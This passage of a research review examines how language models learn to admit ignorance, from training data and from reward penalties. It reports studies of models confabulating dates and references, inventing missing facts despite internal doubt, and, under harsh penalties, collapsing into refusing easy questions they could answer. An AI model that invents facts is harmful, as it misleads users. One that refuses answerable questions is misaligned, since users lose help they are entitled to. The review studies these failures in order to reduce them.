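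To measure coverage, Goren and colleagues estimate how far each claim narrows down the possibilities. A claim that fits everyone scores 0, and one that fits a single person scores 1. "Born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. In tests on GPT-5.2 and four open models, making doubtful claims vaguer instead of deleting them reduced the average risk across levels of coverage by 21% for biographies and 13% for questions on other subjects. The reduction was largest for GPT-5.2's biographies, at 36%. The method still depends on the model's stated confidence, so false claims with high stated confidence stay in.

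### A model that never says it does not know

With selective answering, the software writes "I don't know" but the model still confabulates. This matters little for a single trivia question, but a model that invents a date early in a long piece of reasoning may build several steps on it before the selector checks the final answer. A developer who releases a model for others to run also can't be sure that they will keep the selector.

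Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, argue that the model itself should express its uncertainty. They trained a model to state its confidence after each answer, using the same reward as Damani and colleagues. After training, the share of its wrong answers with a stated confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

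They also trained a model to write a marker in its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. A small probe then decided whether to search for more information. This triggered a search for 88% of the questions the model would have got wrong, compared with 15% without this training.

Guo and colleagues still leave the final decision to outside software, which can search, ask the user a question or withhold the answer. Their training gives that software a better signal, and it also lets the user see the model's uncertainty when there is no such software.

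## Whether missing admissions of ignorance cause confabulation

Adding admissions of ignorance to the training data makes most sense if the lack of them helped cause confabulation. Nobody can test this by retraining a leading model on a web where people who didn't know an answer said so. But a theorem shows what would happen in a simplified version of that case, and a few groups have trained models on text with unusually many such admissions.

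### Facts that the text states once

Kalai and colleagues call their simplified world the arbitrary-facts model. Its corpus consists of questions and replies. Each question has one right answer, chosen at random, so a model can't infer it from the answers to other questions. Birthdays are an approximate example. Each time a question appears, the reply is the right answer with probability α, which can differ between questions, and "I don't know" otherwise. The corpus contains no wrong answers.

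How often a model errs in this world depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question is answered nowhere else in the corpus. Suppose we remove one example at random and train the model on the rest. If only that example gave somebody's birthday, the model cannot learn the date. The chance of removing such an example is the singleton rate. The rate therefore also estimates how often a new example would contain an answer missing from the training data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

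A base model imitates its corpus, so it gives dates about as often as the text does. If it has never seen a person's birthday, the date it gives will almost always be wrong. The proof treats unseen birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training. This is valid because training could not have depended on them, and it means that no training method can give the model a better than 1 in 365 chance of guessing one correctly.

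The theorem states that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Here *s* is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of training examples, and *W* is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. The 2 stands for the two valid replies to each question. The term with *N* accounts for chance in which examples end up in the corpus, and δ measures the model's miscalibration.

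Suppose a corpus has 100 million examples about birthdays, and 20% of them give the birthday of someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in the corpus. A second corpus is the same, except that "I don't know" replaces the date in three quarters of those examples. For each person, 364 dates are wrong.

| | No admissions | With admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Less 2/364 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
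| Less (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| **Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ** | **18.0%** | **3.0%** |

A model could make more errors than the minimum, so a lower minimum doesn't prove that errors fall. But Kalai and colleagues also describe a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate is at most *s* − *s*/(*W* + 1) + 13/√*N*, if every question has *W* wrong answers. This upper limit is 20.1% for the first corpus and 5.1% for the second. So every well-calibrated model trained on the first corpus makes at least three times as many errors as this model makes on the second.

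This is the best theoretical support for the data-side view. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives an earlier version of the theorem that leaves out questions and admissions of ignorance. In a footnote, Kalai and Vempala remark that a model is unlikely to finish a sentence with "actually never mind, I have no idea" if its training text has no such retractions.

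People who don't know an answer usually write nothing. If they wrote "I don't know" instead, their replies would add to the training text rather than replace the dates in it, but the effect on the model would be much the same. If the corpus gained three such replies for every date it gives for an obscure person, a well-calibrated model asked about such a person would give a date only a quarter of the time.

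### Learning how often, but not when

Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorizes every answer in its corpus. It outputs "I don't know" with probability 1 − α whether or not it has memorized the answer, because the writers said it that often. When it hasn't memorized the answer, it guesses with probability α.

Suppose someone asks such a model for the birthdays of 1,000 obscure people, and the corpus gives 500 of them. The table compares models trained on text with and without admissions of ignorance against a model that answers only when it has the date.

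| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text has no admissions | 501 | 499 | 0 | 50% |
| Three in four replies are admissions | 125 | 125 | 750 | 50% |
| Answers only when it has the date | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0% |

The admissions remove three quarters of the wrong answers and three quarters of the right ones, so a date from the second model still has an even chance of being wrong.

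Abstaining at random like this is never the best policy, however bad errors are. If each wrong answer loses a fixed number of points, the second model always scores a quarter of what the first does. It therefore scores higher only when the first model's score is below zero, and in that case a model that always abstained would beat both.

Real text may teach a model somewhat more than this. Writers are more likely to admit ignorance about a village priest's birthday than about Einstein's, so α is lower for the priest. A model that copies these rates will say "I don't know" mostly about obscure people, and it probably knows less about them too. But among equally obscure people, it will abstain equally often whether or not it has learned their birthdays.

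The theorem also assumes that a writer's decision to answer is independent of whether the answer appears elsewhere in the corpus. In real text the two are probably related, since few people write down a fact that few people know. A model might then learn that "I don't know" tends to follow questions for which it can recall nothing. The arbitrary-facts model excludes this possibility by assumption, so it can't show that real text fails to teach it.

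### Errors with other causes

The theorem applies to base models because they are usually well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues measure δ by taking all the replies to which the model gives a probability above 1/*W* and comparing how often the model produces them with how often they appear in the corpus. If these frequencies differed, scaling the replies' probabilities up or down would lower the training loss, so training tends to remove the difference.

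Later training can increase δ, which may be good for this purpose. A model trained on the first corpus, where everybody gives a date, makes no errors if it says "I don't know" whenever it has not seen the birthday. Its δ is about 20%, because it abstains on about a fifth of questions while the corpus never does, and subtracting this from the bound leaves zero. The theorem therefore doesn't make confabulation inevitable in an assistant. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) likewise states that such bounds can be used to predict error rates only for models that are sufficiently well calibrated.

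A model can't avoid errors just by being poorly calibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study how often a model makes statements that are not in its training data. They assume that only a small share of the possible new statements are true, and that nothing in the data distinguishes the true ones. If the share is one in 365, on average at least 364 in 365 of a model's new statements will be false, whether or not it is calibrated. A larger corpus won't help as long as the model keeps making new statements. To avoid these errors, a model that has never seen a person's birthday must write something other than a date, and it has to learn that wording somewhere.

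*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) supports the link between errors and facts stated once. Miao and Kearns trained very simple models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts stated once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The models also became less calibrated, which may be why errors rose only half as fast as the share of facts stated once.

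Miao and Kearns also reduced errors without adding any admissions of ignorance. They fine-tuned Google's T5-Small on invented biographies and, near the end of training, repeated 5% of the examples ten times. This reduced false statements in the biographies it then wrote by about 40%. But the model chose whom to write about, and repetition made it write more often about people it had learned well. When the researchers named a person and had it fill in the birthday, it was about as inaccurate as before, so the method would do little for a user who asks about a particular person. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased errors, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%.

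Missing admissions of ignorance also can't explain why models get widely repeated facts wrong. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a base model to make up facts that its corpus states several times, such as the titles of published articles. Yet models often invent references. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, none gave the right title or year. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store every title along with everything else it has to learn.

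Other errors have nothing to do with memory. When asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Models also repeat misconceptions that appear as fact in their training text.

An admission of ignorance could still be the best reply in some of these cases. A model that has failed to store a title would do better to say so than to invent one, even if a shortage of admissions in its training text didn't cause the failure. Teaching models to admit ignorance could therefore reduce errors that the shortage doesn't explain.

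### A corpus full of professed ignorance

If a shortage of admissions of ignorance were the main problem, a model trained on text full of them should do better. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* comes close to testing this. The researchers trained a 318-million-parameter model from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, including histories, Confucian classics, Buddhist and Daoist texts, medical works and poems. They removed all English letters and Arabic numerals, and used no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

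They first tested whether the model could tell real from invented history, using three sets of 92 opening lines. In one real line, the general Huo Qubing marches out from Longxi. In an invented one, the emperor Taizong orders a campaign against the Arab Empire. The third set attached an invented act to a real event. In one of these lines, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, which he did in 1057, and then presents the art of flying.

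The measure was perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average of −log *p* over the words of a text. A perplexity of 30 means the model was as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. Perplexity averaged 31.3 for real events, 74.7 for invented ones and 132.8 for the mixed ones. It was therefore 2.39 times as high for invented events as for real ones, and 4.24 times as high for mixed events as for real ones.

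The paper argues that the model had learned facts and not only wording, since the complete real lines appeared at most once in the corpus. This is not quite convincing, because the words for "Huo Qubing marched out from Longxi" appeared 40 times, while those for a campaign against the Arabs never appeared. But even detecting unfamiliar wording could help a model abstain at the right times.

The researchers then had seven checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) each write 30 to 50 continuations for each prompt, and counted phrases such as "do not know", "have not heard" and "this foolish minister". On average, the model used such phrases in 8.3% of its replies to familiar questions but only 3.5% of its replies to unfamiliar ones. When asked what the internet was, it wrote something like a Qing dynasty order about manufacturing and shipping goods, and when asked whether a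 cat could be emperor, it said yes.

The model had probably learned that these courtly formulas belong in a certain kind of conversation, and questions about the internet don't resemble one.

The researchers repeated both tests with the English GPT-2 models and the Japanese rinna models, using 30 opening lines of each kind and a separate set of questions.

| Model | Parameters | Surprise at invented events (real = 1) | Surprise at mixed events (real = 1) | Doubt on familiar questions | Doubt on unfamiliar questions |
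|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 318 million | 2.39 | 4.24 | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 1.70 | 2.57 | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 2.09 | 3.24 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 2.47 | 3.78 | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.56 billion | 2.51 | 3.87 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| rinna Small | 110 million | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| rinna Medium | 336 million | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
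| rinna 1B | 1.3 billion | 1.57 | 1.71 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Larger models in each family were better at telling real events from invented ones, and the two smallest Japanese models could not do it at all. None of the eight models expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions. GPT-2 XL continued "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people".

The small number of questions weakens these results. The English test had 10 familiar questions and 20 unfamiliar ones, and the Japanese test had five of each. The 0.7% figure is a single reply in 150. GPT-2 XL, the largest model, did express more doubt about unfamiliar questions. That difference could easily be due to chance, but tests this small could also miss a real effect.

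The Chinese result also has problems. The seven checkpoints come from one training run and resemble one another, so the paper calls the difference between 8.3% and 3.5% suggestive. The keyword count is also crude, because the Chinese phrase for "do not know" doesn't show who doesn't know. The count may include a general in a story who is unaware of an ambush. The paper also reports that the model got better at recognizing real events during training while its expressions of doubt stayed flat, but it tracked recognition with only three opening lines of each kind.

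Each side can find some support in the experiment. How often a model professes ignorance seems to depend on its corpus, which fits the data-side view. The Japanese models, trained partly on Wikipedia, hardly ever did so. The Chinese model's corpus contained many professions of ignorance, but this did not lead the model to use them when it was ignorant. Supporters of the data-side view can reply that a courtier's show of modesty isn't an admission of ignorance, and that a corpus of sincere admissions might have taught the model something different.

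### A corpus written to include refusals

*It's All Training* (2026) provides better evidence for that reply. Researchers at the French company PleIAs and several universities used language models to write SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens based mainly on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. They then trained models on it from scratch by next-word prediction, without separate fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

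Most questions in SYNTH get an answer based on a Wikipedia passage. The researchers worried that a model trained only on such exchanges would learn to always answer. So in 20% of the examples meant to teach facts, the question is absurd, ambiguous or otherwise unsuitable, and the reply is a refusal, a correction of the question or a hedge.

They asked their largest model, which has 13 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion at a time, "What do you know about ...?" for 500 subjects from the corpus and 600 Wikipedia subjects not in it. The model abstained on 20% of the corpus subjects and 67% of the others. This wording didn't occur in any of the 5,000 training questions they checked.

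This is strong evidence that text can teach a model more than how often to say "I don't know", because a model that had learned only a rate would have abstained about equally often on both groups. The 20% abstention rate for subjects in the corpus matches the share of refusals in the training examples. That may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if the model had also learned a rate and applied it to subjects it knew.

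When the model described a subject outside the corpus instead of abstaining, only 62% of its checkable claims were correct, compared with 82% for subjects in the corpus. The paper compares it with OLMoE, a model trained on web text, which abstained on only 7% of the subjects outside SYNTH. This is weak evidence about the effect of the refusals, because OLMoE's training text probably covered many of those subjects, and 81% of its checkable claims were correct.

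SYNTH differs from web text in many ways, so its refusals may not fully explain the improvement. Its examples also include reasoning with symbols that mark claims as certain or uncertain. The researchers retrained a smaller model without the reasoning, and others on different corpora, but neither change isolates the effect of the refusals. Training the same model on SYNTH with every refusal removed would measure that effect.

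The refusals in SYNTH also came from models rather than from people admitting ignorance. These models had learned from the output of a leading language model, and they were given a Wikipedia passage for each reply. Their refusals, unlike a courtier's modesty, could therefore depend on what the source contained.

### Models that already know the words

Today's assistants have all learned to say "I don't know", so testing them can show whether knowing the phrase is enough to prevent confabulation. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten assistants with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The test questions included some with no definite answer and some about a passage that lacked the information needed to answer them.

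For each question, they compared the model's scores for the most likely first word of an answer and the most likely first word of an abstention. In 97.6% of cases, the difference between the two scores correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain. It also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81. But on 27% of the unanswerable questions, the answer word scored higher than the abstention word. The share ranged from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

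Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that affected this preference. Parts that favored answering tended to act in earlier layers, while parts that favored abstaining acted in later ones, often too weakly to reverse the preference. The researchers conclude that the models fail to act on what they have detected.

That conclusion does not follow from the AUROC alone, because the scores may separate the two kinds of question on average but fail to identify the 27% that the models answered. In a more persuasive test, a small classifier trained on the activity of those parts decided correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own preference did, so the models had useful information that they weren't using. They also had the words for abstaining, so a shortage of admissions can't be the immediate cause of these errors.

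Pretraining text might still be an indirect cause, if a base model that has seen few admissions of ignorance starts with a strong habit of answering. But later training can change that habit a great deal. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained much more often on SimpleQA than o4-mini did. Differences in pretraining text seem unlikely to explain this, and the way developers score answers is a more likely reason.

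Fine-tuning experiments support a narrower claim, that admissions of ignorance reduce confabulation when they follow the model's own uncertainty. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) reports that a model confabulated less after it was trained to abstain on questions where it gave its own answers a low probability. Extra practice on the same questions without abstentions did not reduce confabulation, so the improvement came from the admissions. The method failed on facts about which the model was confidently wrong, and on the rare subjects where most confabulation occurs.

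### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies varies only whether the admissions in a corpus follow a pattern that a model can apply to itself, which is the point in dispute. Researchers could do this by inventing many people and writing several short biographies of each, including the birthday in every biography for half of the people and in none for the rest. Liu and colleagues already control how familiar a model is with invented facts by varying the number of paraphrases, and they change the answer to "I don't know" when there are too few paraphrases.

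The researchers would then add exchanges in which someone asks for a person's birthday. There would be three corpora, identical except for the replies.

| Corpus | Reply if the biographies give the birthday | Reply if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| No admissions | The date | A date found nowhere else |
| Random admissions | The date half the time, otherwise "I don't know" | A date found nowhere else half the time, otherwise "I don't know" |
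| Matched admissions | The date | "I don't know" |

The random and matched corpora would contain the same number of admissions, in the same words. The researchers would leave some people of each kind out of the exchanges and test the models on them.

Next-word training would reward a model for learning the pattern in the matched corpus. A model that had memorized the biographies but couldn't detect when a date was missing would minimize its loss by giving "I don't know" a probability of one half every time. Its average loss on the choice between a date and an admission would then be ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that could detect missing dates would bring this loss close to zero. In the random corpus, detecting them would not lower the loss.

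If a shortage of admissions causes confabulation, models trained on the random and matched corpora should both invent fewer dates than the model trained on the corpus without admissions. The random corpus should also reduce right answers by as large a proportion as it reduces invented dates. If text can teach a model to judge its own knowledge, the model trained on the matched corpus should give the dates it has learned and abstain on the rest. If it abstains equally often on dates it has and hasn't learned, next-word training has not taught it that judgment, and developers would need rewards or a separate selector to make its abstentions useful.

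The design would have to rule out a simpler explanation, that the model abstains whenever a name is unfamiliar. The training text should therefore include some people with many biographies that never mention a birthday, and others with only a few that do. The researchers should also train several models of different sizes on each corpus, since the Classical Chinese results depend heavily on one run of one small model. Giving all the models the same reinforcement learning afterwards would show whether any difference remains.

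Some of the invented people should also have misleading biographies. For example, one could be a woman who organizes a festival every 4 July but whose birthday is never given. Cheang and colleagues found that refusals are hardest to teach when a wrong answer is closely associated with the subject. If the model trained on matched admissions gave this woman's birthday as 4 July, it would have learned to detect when it recalls nothing, but not when its answer is wrong.

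The experiment would not show which of the three corpora the web most resembles. Web text probably falls between the random and matched corpora, but has far fewer admissions of ignorance than either. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the questions people answer with "I don't know" are also the ones whose answers are missing from the rest of the text.

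## Whether rewards teach a model to abstain on the right questions

When wrong answers lose points, a model scores best by answering only when its chance of being right is above the confidence threshold. Reinforcement learning may not find this policy, and could instead produce a model that answers every question or none.

### Four penalties on school mathematics

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on grade-school math problems. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost *L* points. Before this training, 70.1% of the model's answers were right. At that accuracy, answering earns zero points on average, the same as abstaining, when *L* = 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. The researchers chose penalties above and below this figure, trained for 100 steps, and tested the trained models on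 500 new problems. The original model abstained on 2% of them.

| Penalty *L* | Threshold | Abstentions after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | about 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

With the largest penalty, the model abstained on every problem it had solved eight times out of eight before training, though it should have answered most of them. With the two smallest penalties, it still answered most of the problems on which its chance of being right had been below the threshold. Raising the penalty therefore took the model from answering nearly everything to answering nearly nothing, rather than gradually moving the boundary between problems to answer and problems to decline.

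The run with a penalty of 2.93 came closest to the rule. It abstained on 11% of the problems that the original model had solved at most five times out of eight, and on 1% of the rest. It chose roughly the right problems but abstained too rarely. At a threshold of 75%, a model that had not improved should have abstained on nearly all of the first group.

### How hard problems affect easy ones

The signal from any single problem is correct. If the model answers a problem with probability *h* and its answers are right with probability *p*, then in the form of GRPO that Bottman and Oblomkov used, a group of *n* attempts pushes it toward answering by an average of

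(*n* − 1) · *h*(1 − *h*) · [*p*(1 + *L*) − *L*].

The last factor is correctly positive when *p* is above the threshold and negative when *p* is below it. But all problems share the model's parameters, so an update based on one problem also changes how the model responds to the others.

Suppose half of a model's problems are easy and half are hard, and it answers the easy ones correctly 95% of the time and the hard ones 45% of the time. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and abstaining earns 0. Answering then earns an average of 0.95 × 5 − 4 = 0.75 points on an easy problem and 0.45 × 5 − 4 = −1.75 points on a hard one. If every update shifts the model's tendency to answer by the same amount on all problems, the losses on hard problems outweigh the gains on easy ones, and the model stops answering both kinds. It then earns nothing, although answering only the easy half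 would earn an average of 0.375 points per problem. If a wrong answer loses only 1 point, the averages are 0.9 and −0.1, so the model goes on answering both kinds.

Real models can tell problems apart to some extent, so the shift need not be uniform. Bottman and Oblomkov measured it on a different task, deciding whether a conclusion follows from given facts. Training a model on one class of problem moved its verdicts on the other class about as much as on the class it was trained on (a ratio of 1.03). They did not report this ratio for the math problems.

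### A success rate that moves during training

The break-even penalty also rises during training, because the model gets better at the problems it attempts. At a penalty of 2.93, the model needed to be right about 75% of the time for answering to have a higher expected reward than abstaining. Its accuracy started at 70% but passed 75% within 40 steps, while it was still answering most problems. At a penalty of 9.38, it needed 90% accuracy but reached only 77% in one run and 80% in the other, and it stopped answering between steps 40 and 80. A model that stops answering also stops improving, which is why Bottman and Oblomkov describe training as a race.

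Their evidence for the race comes mainly from the logic task, where the roles are different. There, the guaranteed reward goes to an unproved claim, and an honest reply earns a reward only if a program accepts its evidence. In each of nine pairs of runs that started below break-even, one run rewarded valid evidence and the other gave rewards at random with the same initial chance of success. Five of the nine runs that rewarded valid evidence ended mostly honest, and two were undecided. All nine random-reward runs collapsed. Since the average reward was the same at the start, the difference came from rewarding improvement. They ran no such control for abstention.

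Bottman and Oblomkov advise developers to start training with a generous reward, then reduce it once the model's success rate is high enough. On the harder version of the logic task, three runs that started this way stayed at least 67% honest. Three that started with the harsher reward fell to between 4% and 15% honest, and recovered only to between 20% and 47%.

For abstention, this would mean starting with a small penalty and raising it later. Nobody has yet shown that this works, and it would not have helped the model at a penalty of 9.38 unless its accuracy had first passed 90%. A model trained this way might also end up answering everything, like the one that Gao and colleagues first rewarded only for right answers.

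### Why a silent model may stay silent

Developers usually penalize a model for moving far from its starting point, with a term called the KL penalty. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show why this penalty is often not enough to make a model that has stopped answering start again, even if the original model answered nearly every question.

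Let *a* be the probability that the model answers, and let *v* be the log-odds of answering, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), which starts at *v*₀. If β is the strength of the KL penalty, training pushes *v* by an amount proportional to

*a*(1 − *a*) · [*p*(1 + *L*) − *L* − β(*v* − *v*₀)].

The first two terms in the brackets come from the reward, and the last is the pull back to the starting model. The factor *a*(1 − *a*) multiplies all of them. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts. So when the model rarely answers, this factor shrinks both the effect of the reward for answering an easy question and the pull back toward answering.

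The KL penalty doesn't discourage total abstention much either. For a model that originally answered 88% of questions, the penalty is β times −ln 0.12, or about 2.1β. Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for β, so the penalty is at most about a tenth of a point per question. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero toward zero, which looks like progress to a developer who watches only the reward.

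In this theory, collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on average, the model can abstain, and the questions share the parameters that decide between answering and abstaining. Che and colleagues prove that if each question had its own parameter, the model would end up close to the threshold rule.

The researchers tested the theory on trivia with Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose first word had to be either a signal to answer or a refusal. They trained it on a mix of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. They then measured its probability of answering 500 new questions of the kind it usually got right. In all three runs, the median fell from almost 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer those questions, the model still got 94–97% of them right.

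They then repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1. This is good evidence that errors on hard questions caused the model to abstain on easy ones, since it had not lost the ability to answer them.

In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed by step 10. It answered hardly anything for about 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. So collapse isn't always permanent, but 6,000 steps is 60 times as long as Bottman and Oblomkov's whole training run.

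Standard GRPO introduces another distortion when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the model answers in only one of eight attempts and abstains in the rest, that answer's advantage is √7, about 2.6, when it is right and −2.6 when it is wrong, whatever the penalty. A penalty of 4.5 should produce a threshold of 82%, but when answers are this rare it has the same effect as a penalty of 1, which lowers the threshold to 50%. Che and colleagues did not use this division when they trained the full models, so it did not cause the collapse there.

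Neither TruthRL nor Pan and colleagues' TIAR collapsed. Che and colleagues note that both used a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, and suggest that answering gained points on average in the training data for both methods. This explanation fits the tests in which Llama could consult documents, since it got more CRAG questions right than wrong before training. It fits less well without documents, because Llama got more test questions wrong than right but still answered about half of them after TruthRL training. If the training questions were equally hard, the explanation implies that Llama would have abstained more often.

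### Answering everything during training

Che and colleagues' repair is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and its confidence is scored too, using a reward much like the one from Damani and colleagues:

*R* = α*c* + 1 − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the confidence. Software withholds low-confidence answers afterward. The weight α must be above 1. Below that, deliberate errors can pay, and at exactly 1, the incentive to improve vanishes on questions the model never gets right.

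With α = 2, coverage of the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model finished with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. But the confidence came from a linear probe on the model's activations, so in practice the fix is a form of selective answering with better training. The researchers have not tested confidence stated in words.

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the decision to abstain outside the trained model. While the model works on a math problem, a small classifier reads its activations and estimates the chance that the final answer will be right. Software stops the attempt if the estimate falls too low. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, solved 16% of a set of olympiad problems. When the software stopped 90% of its attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34%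 for the other methods tested. A small model's activations can therefore contain enough information to decide whether to abstain on each problem, even if a penalty for errors doesn't teach the model to use it.

### Adjusting the reward to prevent collapse

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, kept abstention in training and tried to make its reward adaptive. To show how a fixed reward fails, they first gave models 1 point for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one, and 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 for an abstention. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved only 19% of the test math problems before training, ended up abstaining on all the training problems when the reward for abstaining was 0.5 or more. Qwen3-8B, which solved 75% of the test problems before training, hardly abstained.

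UCPO compares right and wrong answers only with each other. It then gives each abstention the advantage of a right answer multiplied by

γ = [*W*/(*U* + *W*)] · (1 − *U*) − [*R*/(*R* + *W*)] · *U*,

where *R*, *W* and *U* are the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions among the attempts at a question. With two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, γ is about 0.42, so training encourages abstention. With two right, one wrong and five abstentions, it is about −0.35, and training discourages it.

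After this training, Llama abstained on 39% of the test math problems. Judging by the published scores, it still got about 19% right, while its wrong answers fell from 81% to 42%. It was therefore abstaining selectively, though some newly learned solutions may also have helped keep the share of right answers steady. Abstention was less selective on multiple-choice questions, where wrong answers fell from 56% to 17% but right ones also fell, from 44% to 36%.

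The method has two weaknesses that these averages don't show. The value of γ depends on how often the model abstains, not on how bad an error is, so a developer can't use it to set a chosen threshold. UCPO also skips any question on which all the attempted answers are wrong, so it would not directly train the model to abstain when asked for a birthday it never gets right. This may help explain why, in the tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, UCPO did worse on factual questions than filtering the original model's answers.

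### When only right answers count

Training that rewards only accuracy can make a model abstain less. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some leave out information, such as one that asks how much medicine to give a dog without stating the weight that determines the dose. The researchers made others by deleting the facts from ordinary math problems and keeping the final question. The datasets also contain answerable questions. A language model that agreed with human labels 88% of the time judged whether each reply abstained.

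Two models fine-tuned to reason at length abstained on these questions 24% less, on average, than the models they came from. Longer reasoning made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally did not help them abstain, and it made them worse at abstaining on one set of faulty math problems. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer, and they sometimes invented the missing facts.

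This comparison is limited evidence about rewards, because both models learned to reason mainly by imitating other models' worked solutions. More direct evidence comes from Tülu 3, whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on examples and on human preferences mostly increased appropriate abstention, but decreased it on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct results, reduced appropriate abstention.

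Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found the same effect on math problems with missing or ambiguous information. Standard reinforcement learning could cut a model's refusals of such problems by more than 80%. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training data, appropriate refusals largely returned, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The benefit extended to factual questions. The drop in refusals therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as the scoring, since a model trained only on answerable problems never has a reason to decline one.

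In 2026, Pan and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter model with much larger commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Their model was better at abstaining on questions with no known answer but less accurate on questions about recent facts. This agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that size alone had almost no effect on abstention.

Stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt does not reliably make models abstain when they should. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, warned 11 leading models that a wrong answer could lose up to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, despite error rates above 10%. The newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to stated penalties, but not enough.

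### An easy reward and an easy answer

Zeng and colleagues describe abstention as a shortcut, because it can earn a reward without difficult reasoning. Survey respondents take a similar shortcut when they satisfice, answering "don't know" to save effort. The model or respondent may still have a useful answer. Che and colleagues' fix requires the model to answer every question during training, which resembles the survey advice never to offer a don't-know option.

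Survey respondents who satisfice, saying "don't know" to save effort, will still answer a question that takes none, such as their age. The collapsed models declined the easiest questions along with the hardest, which is not what we would expect from satisficing. Che and colleagues' model also chose between answering and refusing with its first word, and its reward did not depend on how much work followed. It abstained because abstaining had scored better on other questions.

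### Where moderate penalties worked

Mohamadi and colleagues provide the best counterexample to the experiments that ended in collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Two-thirds of the puzzles were easy and the rest were hard. With a penalty of 1, the model abstained on about 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones. Its error rate was below 2%, compared with about 15% for a model trained without a penalty.

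With a penalty of 10, the model came close to abstaining on everything before it recovered. It abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by step 300, while still declining more than 95% of the hard ones. A developer who stopped this run at step 80 would have concluded that it had failed. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on everything and did not recover. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that the race explains this pattern.

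The same method worked on competition math with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B. The shares below come from the researchers' figures.

| Training penalty | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

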